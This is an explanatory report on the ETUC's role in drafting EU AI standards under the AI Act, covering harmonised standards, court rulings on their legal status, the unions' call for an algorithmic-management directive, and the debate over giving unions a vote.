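# European trade unions and the making of AI standards

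## How European AI standards are made and why they matter at work

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) brings together Europe's national trade union confederations and sector federations, and says it represents 45 million workers. It mainly lobbies the EU institutions and negotiates with European employers' organisations. Since 2015, it has also had a committee that follows the writing of technical standards and supports the union experts who help write them (ETUC, 2025).

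A technical standard is a document that describes how to make, test or manage something. Companies follow standards by choice, but EU product law relies heavily on them. The legislature writes general requirements and leaves the detail to private standards organisations. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission has requested it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". This is why the ETUC, as quoted in CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC contributes to EC consultation on the revision of the Standardization Regulation*, thinks such standards can become a "rulebook" for protective equipment, ergonomics and digital tools at work.

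### A CV-screening tool under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses the same division of labour. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including those in employment (point 4). According to *Recital 57*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, this category covers systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers. Lawmakers included these systems because they can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights. They also feared that hiring software would perpetuate discrimination, for example against women, older people or disabled people.

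Suppose a software company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A supermarket chain uses it on 400 applications for a store manager's job, and its recruiter sees the top 20. Under the Act, the software company is the "provider" and the chain is the "deployer".

The Act exempts some systems in the Annex III areas, such as those that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that filters CVs would have trouble qualifying. *Employment Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, discusses the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. It lists CV filtering as a covered use and says that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification. In one of its examples, the Commission denies the exemption to a job agency's matching system, even though caseworkers use the results, because the recommendations directly affect which candidates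 the agency puts forward.

Most of the technical duties fall on the provider. Under the amended Act, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must examine its training data for bias, draw up technical documentation, build in automatic logging, write instructions for the deployer, and design the tool so that a person can understand its output and override it. Article 9 also requires a risk management system that runs for the tool's whole life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them (including under foreseeable misuse), and take measures against them so that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It must also test the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

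A hiring tool trained on past hires might mark down people with gaps in their CVs, many of them mothers returning to work. Article 9 covers that risk, but it doesn't specify how large a gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women is acceptable, what sample the provider should use to measure it, or whether the provider must consult anyone who has been assessed by such a tool. A risk management standard can answer these questions or set out a procedure for the provider to answer them. Either way, its drafters decide much of what the legal duty requires in practice.

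### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process starts when the Commission formally requests standards, specifying which ones it wants and the legal provisions they should support. It sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final. These are two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, develops the standards.

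Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. In its reply to the Commission's call for evidence on the standardisation law, the ETUC (2025) complained that industry has "a predominant role" in shaping harmonised standards. The most important draft for the CV-screening company is on risk management and supports Article 9; another, on quality management, supports Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how the committee put both drafts to an internal ballot, which drew a large number of comments, and how the working group then went through them in "comment resolution" meetings.

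National comments on a European draft come from mirror committees, in which each country's standards body gathers companies, researchers, public authorities and others to work out a national position. A maker of hiring software can argue there that a testing clause is too expensive, and a trade union can argue that it is too weak, if the union has someone to send.

The draft then goes to public enquiry. The national bodies invite comments on it, pass them on and take a position on the text, and the working group revises it. The national bodies approve or reject the final version in a formal vote. The ETUC can take part in the drafting and attach an opinion to the result, but it has no vote.

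An approved standard carries a presumption of conformity only once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. The Commission first checks that the text meets the request and the law, with help from outside specialists known as HAS consultants. The ETUC cites a Commission evaluation in which these consultants gave 68.7% of standards a negative assessment between 2018 and 2022. That figure covers all sectors and includes formal as well as substantive faults, so it does not measure how many drafts would have protected people poorly. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" instead.

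Under the presumption, an authority inspecting the CV-screening company's tool starts by assuming that it complies with Article 9, as far as the standard covers that article, but the authority can still show otherwise. The company may ignore the standard, but it must then describe in its technical documentation how else it met the requirements. Most firms will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard.

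### Who checks the tool, and what the employer decides

No outside assessor has to examine the CV-screening tool before it goes on sale. Among the systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric ones currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Every employment system in point 4 of the annex goes through "internal control". Under this procedure, set out in *Annex VI* of the Act, the provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation.

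The Commission could change this without a new law. Article 43(6), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets it extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether the assessment bodies have the capacity. Until it does, outsiders examine systems after they are sold. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of the decision, and fines for breaching most duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The standard matters more under this arrangement because it is the main thing the provider's staff have to check their own work against, and if it is vague, many problems will pass.

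The standard is much less useful to the supermarket chain. Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. That includes bias in the ranking, but not the chain's decision to use software for hiring at all, the time the recruiter has for each application, or whether anyone ever looks at applicant number 21.

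The provider has to make assumptions about the employer's training and the context in which the tool will run. It also has to design the tool so that recruiters can stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and it can warn them about this in the instructions. But a risk management standard written for providers cannot require the chain to hire a second recruiter.

The employer's own obligations come from Article 26 of the Act. The chain must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it used such a system on its existing staff, it would have to inform them and their representatives first. As a private retailer, it would not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. Nathalie Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* describes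 that duty as applying to public authorities and to credit and insurance scoring.

Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, concludes from a study of the high-risk rules that a framework modelled on product safety does not deal adequately with the imbalance of power between employer and worker. Yusifli calls for separate rules on AI in workplace management. The conclusion fits this example, but it is a weaker objection to the standard than it may seem, because somebody has to decide how a provider tests for bias, and an employer or a works council is badly placed to do so after the purchase.

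### Two court rulings

A dispute about gravel upset lawyers' long-standing view of harmonised standards as private, voluntary documents that were useful in law. A builder, James Elliott Construction, had built a youth centre in Dublin on gravel from Irish Asphalt. The gravel contained pyrite, the floors and ceilings cracked, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. The contract required gravel that met an Irish standard, which copied a European harmonised standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's top court whether it could interpret the European standard.

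In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". It gave two main reasons. First, the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and with it free access to the whole EU market. Second, the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work and decides on publication, even though a private organisation writes the standard. The court held that the standard had these legal effects even though a manufacturer may prove compliance in some other way.

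The same judgment also limited those effects. The construction directive regulated access to the market, so the Irish courts did not have to follow the standard when deciding how a buyer could prove a breach of contract. By similar reasoning, the supermarket chain could still be taken to court under discrimination law over a CV-screening tool that conforms to every listed standard.

The scope of the phrase "part of EU law" is disputed. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that it concerns only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. That narrow reading became harder to defend on 5 March 2024, when the Court applied the same idea to public access to standards. The Commission had refused to give two non-profit groups, one of them Public.Resource.Org, four harmonised standards on toys. The Court annulled the refusal and found an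 overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read standards that form part of EU law.

CEN-CENELEC stressed that the Court had not called the copyright in harmonised standards into question (*Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question*, 2024). Olia Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money* that the European standards organisations hold the copyright and use sales of standards to finance their work. ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose texts underlie many European standards, sued the Commission in December 2024 over its decision to release some of their standards. In April 2026 the Court ruled in a separate case, about ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, that people affected by an EU law must have access to the standards built into it. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that this access has to be free of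 charge.

Under the access rulings, a works council or a rejected applicant should be able to read the risk management standard behind a hiring tool once the Commission has listed it, but by then the text is finished. Neither ruling gave anyone outside the standards bodies a say in the drafting, and the 2016 judgment accepted private authorship because the Commission supervises it. The European Parliament called in July 2017 for more control and accountability over standards, according to *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017). The ETUC wants a clearer definition of the Commission's role in assessing and approving standards. Either side can cite the 68.7% figure, because the Commission's checkers evidently do refuse drafts, but the drafters evidently often send them texts that are not ready.

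### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties described above binds the CV-screening company yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended Article 113 in July 2026 to delay them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, to the systems in Annex III, which include all the employment uses. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The same amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. According to the recitals, late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay, along with the late appointment of national authorities.

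The wait will be longer for some tools. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 applies this rule to the type and model, not to each copy. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years without meeting Article 9. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so the supermarket chain would also be exempt from its Article 26 duties for that version. A town hall that hires with a tool made for public authorities has a firm deadline of 2 August 2030.

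## What the unions want settled by law and not by standards

The ETUC supports many standards. In its resolution *Trade unions and the world of standardisation* (2024), it calls them essential for workers' safety and gives ladders, hairdressers' gloves and cargo bikes as examples. It objects when standards bodies move from products to the management of people. These bodies now write standards on social responsibility, management systems, services and AI, and the ETUC fears that some of these standards will conflict with European labour relations.

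In *Democracy must set the standard* (2024), a Social Europe article sponsored by the ETUC, the confederation's deputy general secretary, Claes-Mikael Ståhl, objected to a move by ISO towards standards on AI, surveillance, sensors and automation in the workplace. He wrote that technical problems need technical solutions and political problems need political ones. In his view, standards bodies are the wrong place to balance the interests of managers and workers, because they exist to set technical standards "by companies for companies". He wants collective bargaining to balance those interests. For international rules he prefers the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions and employers have seats alongside governments.

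A standard for noise meters specifies how to measure decibels, but a standard on performance management might specify how often a warehouse reviews the hourly targets its software sets for workers, and what counts as a good reason for missing one. A union would expect to bargain over both points, but a manager at a certified company could reply that it already follows international best practice. The ETUC complains that certification bodies promote such labels at the expense of the ILO's labour conventions.

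### Oppose, then influence

Under its 2024 resolution, the ETUC opposes new standards projects that interfere with workers' and trade union matters and that it thinks belong in legislation or collective agreements. If a project goes ahead anyway, the ETUC takes part and tries to keep the text from conflicting with national law, EU law or ILO conventions, to make it "worker friendly", and to protect the unions' role in bargaining. It also wants the EU's standardisation law to include a "limit to standardisation", so that standards do not address social issues and fundamental rights.

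If union experts comment on a draft standard about performance management, the drafters can present the result as something the unions helped to write. But the ETUC has no vote on European standards, so it can't stop a project by staying away, and employers would use the finished text either way. Members of parliament often propose amendments to a bill they intend to vote against, without being taken to support it. The time that taking part requires is probably a bigger problem. Ståhl describes the unions' resources for following standards as "vastly inadequate" next to those of companies, and an expert who spends a year softening a standard that the ETUC thinks should not exist has less time to work on a standard for machine guards.

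### Bias, oversight and fundamental rights

It is easy to separate what the law should settle from what standards can settle for a noise meter, but much harder for Article 9 of the AI Act, because the risks it covers include risks to fundamental rights.

Measuring bias in the CV-screening tool, such as the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, is a statistical task, but how large a gap the provider may leave in place is a question of equality. If a standard covers only the measurement, the provider decides how large a gap is acceptable, and it has an interest in being lenient. The ETUC's own demands involve both kinds of question. In its reply to the Commission's first consultation on a planned Quality Jobs Act, the ETUC (2026) complained that the AI Act lacks proper measures against bias in models and algorithms, as opposed to data. Such measures would require tests, and the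 document setting out those tests would be a technical one about a fundamental right.

Human oversight is easier to divide between standards and law. A standard can require a screen that shows why a hiring tool ranked an applicant low and a button that lets the recruiter reverse the ranking, but it can't protect a recruiter who often reverses rankings from a manager who thinks this takes too long. The ETUC wants the law to provide that protection.

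A literal ban on standards that address fundamental rights would probably backfire under the current AI Act, because it would remove the detail that standards add to Article 9 without putting any into the law. Ståhl's version is more workable. He wants limits on standardisation once it affects fundamental rights, and he credits the AI Act with the right order, since legislators first decided where standards have a place. His approach would mean that the legislature sets the acceptable gap in shortlisting rates, or at least decides who must agree to it, and the standard explains how to measure it. The AI Act neither sets the gap nor decides who must agree to it, which leaves the drafters in JTC 21 with decisions that, by the ETUC's own reasoning, aren't theirs to make.

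### The case for a directive

In December 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, the ETUC (2022) declared it unsuitable for regulating AI at work and called for a separate directive. One reason was that the Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is meant for building the single market and excludes rules on the rights and interests of workers. The ETUC wanted to use Article 153 instead, which lets the EU set minimum requirements for working conditions. It also objected that providers of hiring software would assess themselves, that private standards organisations would settle the details, and that information about a system would go to its user, who at work is the employer.

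Unions also feared that the Act would stop countries from restricting AI at work. Article 2(11) of the final text largely addressed this by allowing the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The ETUC acknowledges that several countries have used this freedom, but expects protection to remain uneven across the EU.

Article 26(7) helps workers more directly by requiring employers to inform staff before using a high-risk system, but it doesn't require employers to consult anyone. The ETUC calls for far more in its 2022 resolution and later demands.

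| Subject | What the AI Act gives workers | What the ETUC wants in a directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI systems, mainly high-risk ones | All algorithmic systems that process workers' data or affect their employment, with or without AI |
| Information | Notice before the employer uses a high-risk system | Also the training data, the purpose, who has access to the data, and the effects on stress, skills and discrimination |
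| Influence | No right to consultation or bargaining | Involvement of unions and workers' representatives from development and purchase to review, with outside experts at the employer's expense |
| Monitoring | A ban on most emotion recognition at work | No algorithmic monitoring unless a collective or company agreement allows it |
| Decisions | Competent people oversee the system, and those affected can ask for an explanation | A person makes every decision that affects the employment relationship, and workers can challenge and overturn automated ones |
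| Assessment | Most private employers need not assess the impact on fundamental rights | Every employer assesses the effects on working conditions, rights and equality, before use and regularly afterwards |

Of the unions' demands, the one on monitoring would change the most. A supermarket chain would need a signed agreement with a union or works council before it could use software to track how fast its cashiers work. This amounts to a veto, so employers have reasons to resist it well beyond the added paperwork.

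AI standards are also limited in scope. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026), which reports on an OECD survey of employers, notes that most of the tools firms use to manage workers are not AI. A scheduling program that follows fixed rules can assign someone bad shifts just as a neural network can, but no AI standard will cover it.

The ETUC has repeated the call several times. Its March 2025 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, took the EU's Platform Work Directive as a model. That 2024 law gives people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, rights to information, human oversight and review of automated decisions. The ETUC wants similar rights for everyone, since a rider may now have stronger safeguards than a warehouse worker whose boss uses the same kind of software. In October 2025 the deputy general secretary,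 Isabelle Schömann, wrote to members of the European Parliament asking them to support a dedicated directive, and said the ETUC's member organisations were unanimous.

### The unions' evidence

Part of the evidence comes from the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research centre linked to the ETUC. The 2022 resolution cites several works by the ETUI researcher Aida Ponce Del Castillo, including a 2020 brief on why workers need AI regulation. It also cites Ponce Del Castillo on "AI literacy", which here means that workers can both operate AI and judge how it affects their occupation.

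In its 2026 reply, the ETUC relies on four case studies that Ponce Del Castillo published in 2024:

- In the United Kingdom, an algorithm assigned school-leaving grades in 2020 after the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams. It relied heavily on each school's past results and marked down many students, and teachers could do little about it.
- Dutch tax authorities used risk profiles that took nationality into account, and wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2012 and 2019.
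- The French tax administration searched satellite images for undeclared swimming pools, and largely left its own land surveyors out of the system's design.
- Serbia automated decisions on welfare eligibility. Social workers could not correct the data or override the results, and thousands of people lost benefits.

All four cases are good evidence that people need the power to overrule software, but weaker evidence for a labour directive, because each system belonged to a public authority and none managed staff. The ETUC calls the parallels with work "structurally similar", which is plausible for the surveyors and social workers, who lost control over their professional judgement.

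The ETUC cites an ETUI analysis of job quality that links automated management to more hectic and unpredictable work, more work in free time and less job security. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The software may cause the strain, or firms with stressful jobs may buy more of it. Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains of new technology and improved job quality. The result is encouraging, but the experiment covered three German firms, which is a narrow basis for an EU-wide law.

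### The employers' reply

In its response of 27 January 2026 to the same consultation, the employers' confederation BusinessEurope (2026) agrees with the Commission that the EU "already has a comprehensive regulatory framework" for algorithmic management, made up of the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and labour and social law. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) sees no current need for more AI-specific labour law. The German employers' confederation BDA (2026) goes further and says that too many EU laws already regulate the subject.

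The OECD survey offers the unions some support. Stan reports that 67% of American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe, and attributes the difference to the law. European rules and unions evidently restrain employers already, though a survey can't separate the effects of EU law, national law and bargaining.

The ETUC unintentionally gives the employers another argument by saying that introducing AI at work is a substantial change in work organisation under a 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. If so, many employers already have to consult their staff before they install such a system, and a new law would mainly remove doubt about this duty.

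Still, the existing laws leave a gap. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The ETUC adds that the AI Act does not cover compliance with labour law or involve labour inspectorates. The ETUC also doubts that the framework will stay as strong as employers describe, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen parts of the AI Act and the GDPR. The ETUC objected that the changes would give employers more room to use workers' data on the ground of "legitimate interest" and allow more automated decisions without human control.

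### From Parliament's vote to the Quality Jobs Act

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a proposal on algorithmic management. Its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) adopts much of the ETUC's list. It covers every worker and employer and takes its definitions from the Platform Work Directive, so it also covers software that is not AI. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives on new systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. They could not process data on workers' emotions, private conversations or time off, or try to predict who will join a union. A person would always have to decide on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline.

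Parliament stopped short of the ETUC's most ambitious demands. It asked for consultation rather than agreement, so an employer could still install a system the union opposed. A worker could ask for a review of a decision but could not overturn it. Parliament also made its request conditional on an impact assessment, including the effects on competitiveness and small firms.

The Commission answered on 10 March 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), it repeated its general commitment to respond to such requests with legislation, but said this would depend on its consultation of unions and employers. It wanted to focus on enforcing and clarifying existing law, and add "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. A parliamentary source called the letter "real doublespeak".

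These rules would probably go into the Quality Jobs Act, which is also meant to cover health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) gave unions and employers until 28 September to comment, after which they could choose to negotiate their own agreement. The ETUC has little reason to rely on such negotiations, since employers' organisations pulled out of telework talks in 2023 after 13 months. It welcomed the consultation but complained that the Commission too often listed guidance and awareness-raising as options where workers need binding law.

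The Commission had not adopted the proposal by the end of November 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, hoped it would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Finnish unions' lobbying office in Brussels, said in Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that she feared the political climate would weaken the rules.

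Even a strong proposal would take years to reach a workplace. Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on it, and if it is a directive, each country would then have to write it into national law. That last step can be slow. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the laws required by the Platform Work Directive, but the day before the deadline only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The AI Act's employment rules will probably apply before any new directive does, and the standards that support them will then settle some of the questions that the ETUC wanted to keep out of standards.

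### Machinery: when the law behind a standard is missing

The ETUC accepts standards for highly technical workplace AI, such as software that decides when a forklift should brake, but it objects here that the EU has removed the law that the standards supported.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift with an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver stops just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself.

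Ståhl and Romani write that lawmakers, after lobbying from parts of the machinery industry, took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules to avoid duplication with the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The Commission now has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

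Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani welcome the continuity but insist that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". A forklift maker may follow a standard's clause on keeping logs, but if the Machinery Regulation doesn't require logs, an inspector has no basis for penalising a competitor that leaves them out.

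The argument is sound, but the article's phrase "two-year limbo" overstates the immediate loss. The high-risk rules on AI in other products don't apply until August 2028 either, so under the new timetable the forklift would not have had to meet them before then. Workers lose out if the Commission misses its deadline or carries over only some of the requirements. Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component" any further, which could leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category.

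## What say the unions have, and the argument over votes

The ETUC owes its place in European standardisation to Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law that governs the system. Annex III of that regulation (not the AI Act's Annex III) provides for European organisations that represent consumers, the environment, workers and small firms, with EU funding. The ETUC speaks for workers. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for the officers of their technical committees, lists what these organisations may do:

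- observe the work of any technical committee, including JTC 21, and read its working documents
- send experts to any working group, with the same rights as the other experts there
- comment on a draft during the public enquiry and again during the formal vote
- attach a favourable or unfavourable opinion to the draft at either stage
- take part in governing bodies such as the general assemblies and technical boards

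The seat in the working group is probably the most useful of these. If a draft requires the maker of a CV-screening tool to test it with "representative users", a union expert can propose including people whom such tools have rejected. The software company's expert has no greater right to speak, and the group may accept the change because members find it sensible or because they want to finish the draft.

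Only the Annex III organisations have the right of opinion. National bodies can see the opinion while the ballot is open, and CEN and CENELEC present it alongside the results, but it does not count in the ballot. The ETUC could file an unfavourable opinion on the risk management standard, and all 34 national bodies could still approve it.

A national body could read the opinion and change its mind, but by then it has probably settled its position at home. In its part of the presentation, the ETUC calls the right "nice to have", but with "limited teeth", and says it uses it very little.

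### Winning votes country by country

To affect the result, the unions have to persuade the national bodies, and the ETUC points out that it does not have 34 experts to cover them all. The number of countries it would need to block a draft depends on the approval threshold and the weight of each country's vote, which CEN and CENELEC set in their internal regulations.

A simplified example shows how many members the unions would have to win over to block a draft. Suppose that all 34 members vote, that their votes count equally, and that a draft needs two-thirds in favour. Twenty-three votes would pass it, so the unions would need twelve against. If ten members abstained and abstentions didn't count, nine against would be enough. These are not the actual CEN-CENELEC thresholds, and if votes were weighted by population, for instance, winning over Germany, France and Italy would help far more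 than winning over Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg.

Having one union representative in each of twelve mirror committees would take twelve people for a single draft. The ETUC has about 14 to 17 experts active in technical committees, covering subjects from face masks to wind turbines. National unions can send their own people, who speak the language, but those people need time, training and often a paid membership.

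Unions that join a committee may still be outvoted. The ETUC's *Additional remarks to Questionnaire regarding regulation 1025/2012*, a paper from 2024, describes how unions paid to join the Belgian and German mirror committees on aircraft cabin air quality between 2018 and 2022. The wider aviation industry had more members and outvoted them. On the Dutch committee on tobacco standards, the tobacco industry held eight of the ten seats and repeatedly outvoted two public authorities, the Dutch public health institute and the Dutch product safety authority, which both left in 2018.

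In both cases one industry had a great deal at stake, so they are weak evidence of how unions fare in an ordinary committee. The ETUC concedes that it has no statistics of its own. It cites a study the Commission published in 2020, which put the share of national technical bodies with "relevant" societal representation at between 13% and 21% over five years. That is low, although many of the bodies without such representation presumably deal with subjects that don't concern unions, such as screw sizes.

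### What it costs to take part

The ETUC's secretariat has about 55 staff, and the equivalent of 3.6 full-time posts goes to standards. Its standards committee meets twice a year, and task forces follow particular areas, including AI. Before it joins a technical committee, the ETUC asks whether the project directly affects workers, whether it has someone with the right expertise, and whether it can afford the work for several years.

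The ETUC calls the system "pay to play". A company that sends an engineer to meetings for three years helps write the standard its products must meet, so it can hope to recover the cost through sales. A union has no products to sell and cannot recover the cost this way. The Commission helps fund the ETUC's work at European level, but national unions may face high participation fees as well as the cost of their experts' time.

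The ETUC could move more of its staff to standards, but it would then have fewer people to lobby for legislation.

Money alone would not solve the unions' problems, because many European standards start in international bodies. According to the ETUC's 2024 paper, ISO develops more than 30% of CEN's standards, and more than 70% of CENELEC's originate in IEC. The ETUC is happy with its automatic access to European technical committees, but has no such access in ISO. Its experts may therefore not see a text until it reaches Brussels, after companies and national bodies have settled most of it internationally.

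### The 2022 amendment

In 2022 the EU amended Regulation 1025/2012 so that only national standards bodies can decide on standards requested by the Commission. According to the regulatory monitoring service Chemycal, the amendment aims to strengthen the member states' representation in the European standards organisations' decisions and to promote European values.

CEN and CENELEC already voted through their national members, so the amendment took no vote away from the ETUC. But it made this arrangement harder to change, because the law would now prevent CEN and CENELEC from letting Annex III organisations vote on the AI Act standards.

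The ETUC's later papers take a different view of national delegation. In its July 2025 reply to the Commission, the ETUC argued that national delegation leaves the system largely under the influence of established players, many of them from outside Europe, and that foreign interests therefore often come before the European public interest. The EU had strengthened the national bodies partly to protect European values. Both could be right if foreign companies can influence a national position through their European subsidiaries, but the ETUC gives no figures on how often this happens.

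### What the unions ask for

In 2024 the ETUC did not want a full revision of the regulation, only "targeted adaptations". A year later it was also calling for an end to what it described as the "de facto monopoly" of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation. Besides keeping standards technical, the two papers ask for the following:

- **Free participation.** The Commission should keep funding the European work, and member states should fund their national unions directly.
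- **A named place.** The regulation mentions trade unions in its recitals. The ETUC wants the term in the main text, next to or instead of "social interests".
- **Duties on national bodies.** They should encourage and help unions to join mirror committees, and report on what they have done.
- **Access to new organisations.** Any other body that gets to write harmonised standards must guarantee unions effective participation in its governance and its drafting.
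- **Access to common specifications.** The Commission should use these only when the standards bodies can't deliver, and should involve unions in writing them.
- **Closer public control.** Along with a clearer role for the Commission, the ETUC wants a stronger system of HAS consultants.

Neither paper proposes giving the ETUC its own vote. The 2024 paper comes closest when it suggests that the EU consider having national governments adopt harmonised standards, or vote on them, at the end of the process.

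That might be worth more to the unions than a vote in CEN and CENELEC. A labour ministry that disliked the risk management standard could oppose it even if the country's standards body had approved it, and unions have far more practice at lobbying ministries than at drafting test methods. The arrangement would also add a political stage to an already slow process. The 2025 reply omits the idea.

### Should the unions vote?

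Most of the case for a union vote has to come from the ETUC's general arguments for more influence. The most obvious argument is that standards affect workers. The regulation's recitals state that standards can have a broad impact on workers' safety and working conditions, and the ETUC cites these recitals when it asks for guaranteed funding.

Unions also know how people use equipment and software in practice. A union representative may know, for example, that recruiters click away a warning about over-reliance forty times a day, while an engineer may assume they read it. But this knowledge is most useful while the experts are still writing the standard, and unions already have the right to attend the drafting meetings. A vote would help if the other experts ignored the unions.

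The legal effect of harmonised standards is a weaker reason for a vote than it first seems. In its 2024 paper, the ETUC says that "market driven, privately governed bodies" cannot lay down public values, above all in standards that form part of EU law. This argument gives more support to the ETUC's demand to keep questions of public values out of standards, since a standards body would still be private if the ETUC had a vote in it. A vote could even weaken that demand, because the ETUC would find it harder to disown a standard it had voted on.

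CEN and CENELEC defend the present system with the national delegation principle, and assure their officers that the right of opinion does not change it. Under this principle, each country settles its differences at home and casts one vote, for which its standards body is responsible. A separate European vote for unions would let them influence the result twice, first in the mirror committee and then in the ballot. This objection is fair where unions take part nationally, but much weaker in countries where they can't afford to.

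It would also be hard to decide who else should vote. BDA's *Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* (2026) complains that the current regulation explicitly mentions only the workers' side. The German employers want equal treatment as social partners and recognition as representatives of the public interest. If the ETUC got a vote, they would certainly ask for one too, and consumer, environmental and small-business organisations would have as good a claim. (On one point BDA is close to the unions: it wants the new regulation to leave out companies' in-house human resources work.)

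For ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, ISO departed from its usual adoption procedure and organised the work around six stakeholder groups. The ETUC cites this as evidence that social standards need a different process. The precedent is useful, but the work lasted from 2003 to 2010 and produced guidance rather than a standard that carries a presumption of conformity with EU law.

One vote would not achieve very much. If each of the four interests in Annex III had one vote, equal to a national body's, the workers' vote would be one of 38. It would matter in a close ballot and give the ETUC something to bargain with, but the support of twelve national mirror committees would help it much more.

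Speed is a weaker objection, because counting 38 votes takes no longer than counting 34. Delays come from reaching agreement, and the ETUC says that national bodies often cause them already. The Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, and will not welcome further delay. The ETUC supports faster procedures as long as they do not weaken consensus, inclusiveness or legal checks.

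The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers, unions and civil society groups, takes a position close to the ETUC's. The committee's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for stronger union participation with adequate funding, and insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. It also recommends checking standardisation requests before work on the standards begins. Such a check could be more useful to the unions than a vote at the end, because it could keep an unsuitable subject out of a request.

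### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) emphasises speed and wider participation for smaller firms. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four.

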